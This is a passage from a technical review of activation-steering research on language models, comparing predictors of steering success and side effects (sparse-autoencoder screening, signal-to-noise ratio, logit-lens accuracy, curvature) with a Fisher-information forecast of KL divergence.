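| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder vector | 0.35 with stability | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logit footprint | 0.46 with spread | 0.63 | 0.45 |

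The combined forecasts are fairly good, but some of their success at predicting spread may come from the size of the edit, because a feature with a larger effect on the model tends to disturb more later features. To account for this, the study's screening test divides the spread by the size of the change in the logits. The study used the predictors to select 25 to 32 features expected to steer cleanly and an equal number expected to steer messily, with similar predicted effect sizes in both groups. It then tested both groups on new passages.

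| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Spread per unit of effect, clean | Spread per unit of effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Screening improved stability on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, and reduced spread on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other differences were not statistically significant. The reduction in spread was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, at 26%, and only about 4% on Gemma-2-2B. On GPT-2 Small, it was no longer statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

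The best predictor probably changes from model to model because the sets of features also differ. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M have the most crowded features. Gemma-2-2B's features are much less crowded, but many more of them are active together. Llama-3.1-8B's logit footprints vary the most, which gives the predictor based on them more variation to use. Four models are too few to establish these explanations, particularly because they use three different types of sparse autoencoder.

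A further test used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, but replaced its 32,000 features with a finer set of 128,000. The combined predictors still worked, but screening now improved stability instead of reducing spread. A screening rule fitted to one set of features may therefore not transfer to another, even within the same model.

None of these predictors is Fisher information. The logit footprint is roughly related to it, but leaves out the later layers' Jacobian and the model's current token probabilities. The Fisher forecast could be added as another predictor. Testing it against KL divergence or benchmark scores would be more useful than testing it against spread, because a later feature can change without making the model's answer wrong.

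### Predicting whether steering will work

A steering vector can reliably change its target and still damage other abilities, or fail to change its target and do no damage. Predictors of reliability therefore don't forecast damage, although some use closely related measurements.

Several forecasts use the examples from which the steering vector is built. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

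Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the groups' covariances. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as how quickly the desired answer's logit rises relative to the undesired answer's as edit strength increases. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio was high when μ pointed close to that direction.

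Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that better separation could come with worse fluency or worse performance on other tasks, which they did not test. This is plausible because, if one adds μ without rescaling it, a longer μ raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and the Fisher forecast ½ α² μᵀGμ. The vectors that look most reliable could then do the most damage at a given α.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a predictor based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The predictor is the share of prompts for which this produces the correct next token. On five models, its highest value over the layers was correlated with the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 computed across 24 pairs of categories.

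Billa also comes closest to connecting reliability with damage, by dividing each steering effect by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. The logit-lens score correlated with this ratio at 0.63 to 0.65 on three models. But the score already predicts the steering effect, which is the numerator, so this correlation could appear even if the score didn't predict KL divergence at all. Testing the score against KL divergence alone, at a fixed edit strength, would be more informative.

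Another of Billa's measurements is more closely related to Fisher information. Billa adds small random vectors at a layer and records how much the logits change. Steering worked less well at layers where the logits changed more, with a correlation of −0.71. That fits the argument that an edit at an earlier layer passes through more layers that can amplify it. But steering success and the change in logits both also vary with depth, so the correlation doesn't show that amplification causes steering to fail.

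### Curvature and steering failures

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, used curvature to explain why steering can be unreliable. They measured how the loss on a chosen target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, curves as the steering vector changes. Most of this curvature typically comes from a term with the same form as the pullback Fisher metric, JᵀHJ.

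They estimated the 15 directions with the greatest curvature and removed them from the steering vector. These directions contained only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but they can still account for most of a quadratic forecast. Suppose 3% of the squared length lies in directions with 100 times the curvature of the rest. Those directions contribute 3/(3 + 0.97), or 76%, of the forecast. Removing them would cut the forecast to about a quarter while shortening the vector by only 1.5%.

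The tests covered three models on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each. In all 36 combinations, steering only along the high-curvature part of the vector pushed between 53% and 100% of inputs away from the intended behaviour. Removing that part improved open-ended steering in all 25 cases tested.

This suggests that small components in sensitive directions can have large, unwanted effects. Azizi and colleagues measured success at the target behaviour but not losses in other abilities. They also averaged the curvature over prompts for the target task. Applying the same method to arithmetic prompts would show which parts of a vector are likely to disturb arithmetic. Comparing GSM8K scores with and without those parts would test the prediction.

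### Predictions from the first few steered tokens

Some predictors require a short run of the edited model, so they can detect a bad edit early, but not before steering starts. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered answers as too weak, successful or too strong. An edit counted as too strong if the model no longer answered the prompt coherently. They trained a classifier to predict these labels by comparing activations with and without steering over up to the first six generated tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier's average F1 score across the three outcomes was about 0.7.

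*Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) used changes in entropy, KL divergence and attention during generation to predict judges' scores for steering quality. The predictions explained 47% of the variance in one judge's scores and 54% in another's. The scores included coherence, so the predictions are somewhat relevant to fluency damage, but they have little relevance to arithmetic or general knowledge because all the answers began with the prompt "I think".

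### How the forecasts compare with the Fisher estimate

The table compares forecasts that one can make before running the full edit. "Calibrated" means that the predicted size matches the measured size without fitting a new scale.

| Forecast | Inputs | Cost | Predicts sign? | Predicts size? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-specific Fisher | Model, edit and prompts for the ability | About three runs per prompt for one vector | No | KL divergence | For KL divergence from small edits; untested for benchmark scores |
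| Cosine similarity | Two steering vectors | Almost none | Yes, but the same in both directions | Weak ranking | No |
| Propagation (Ong and colleagues) | Steering vector and judged unsteered answers | Up to about 2,000 answers, then one dot product per pair | Yes, 68–78% correct for the largest predictions | Ranking only | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder screening | Feature statistics and side effects of other features | Steering some features to fit the regression | No | Ranking only | Not tested |
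| Signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Activations used to build the vector | Almost none | No | Steering success, not damage | No |
| Logit-lens accuracy (Billa) | Prompts with known next tokens | One run per prompt | No | Steering success, not damage | No |
| Steering curvature (Azizi and colleagues) | Model, vector, 12 prompts and a target token | About 40 seconds per layer | No | Sensitive directions | Not tested against damage |

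The amount of computation given for the Fisher estimate applies only to a vector that is already known. According to Entesari and colleagues, building the full Fisher matrix at the output takes about Vd² operations per predicted token, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the activation's length. With V = 100,000 and d = 4,096, that is about 1.7 trillion operations.

Unlike the rival forecasts, the quadratic forecast is calibrated for small edits, but this doesn't provide a safety limit for larger ones. For edits just before the logits, Entesari and colleagues prove that neither the quadratic forecast nor the true KL divergence can exceed half the squared length of the change in the logits. This limit is usually far too loose to help. If an edit raises each of 100,000 logits by 0.1, the limit is 500 nats, even though the output probabilities don't change.
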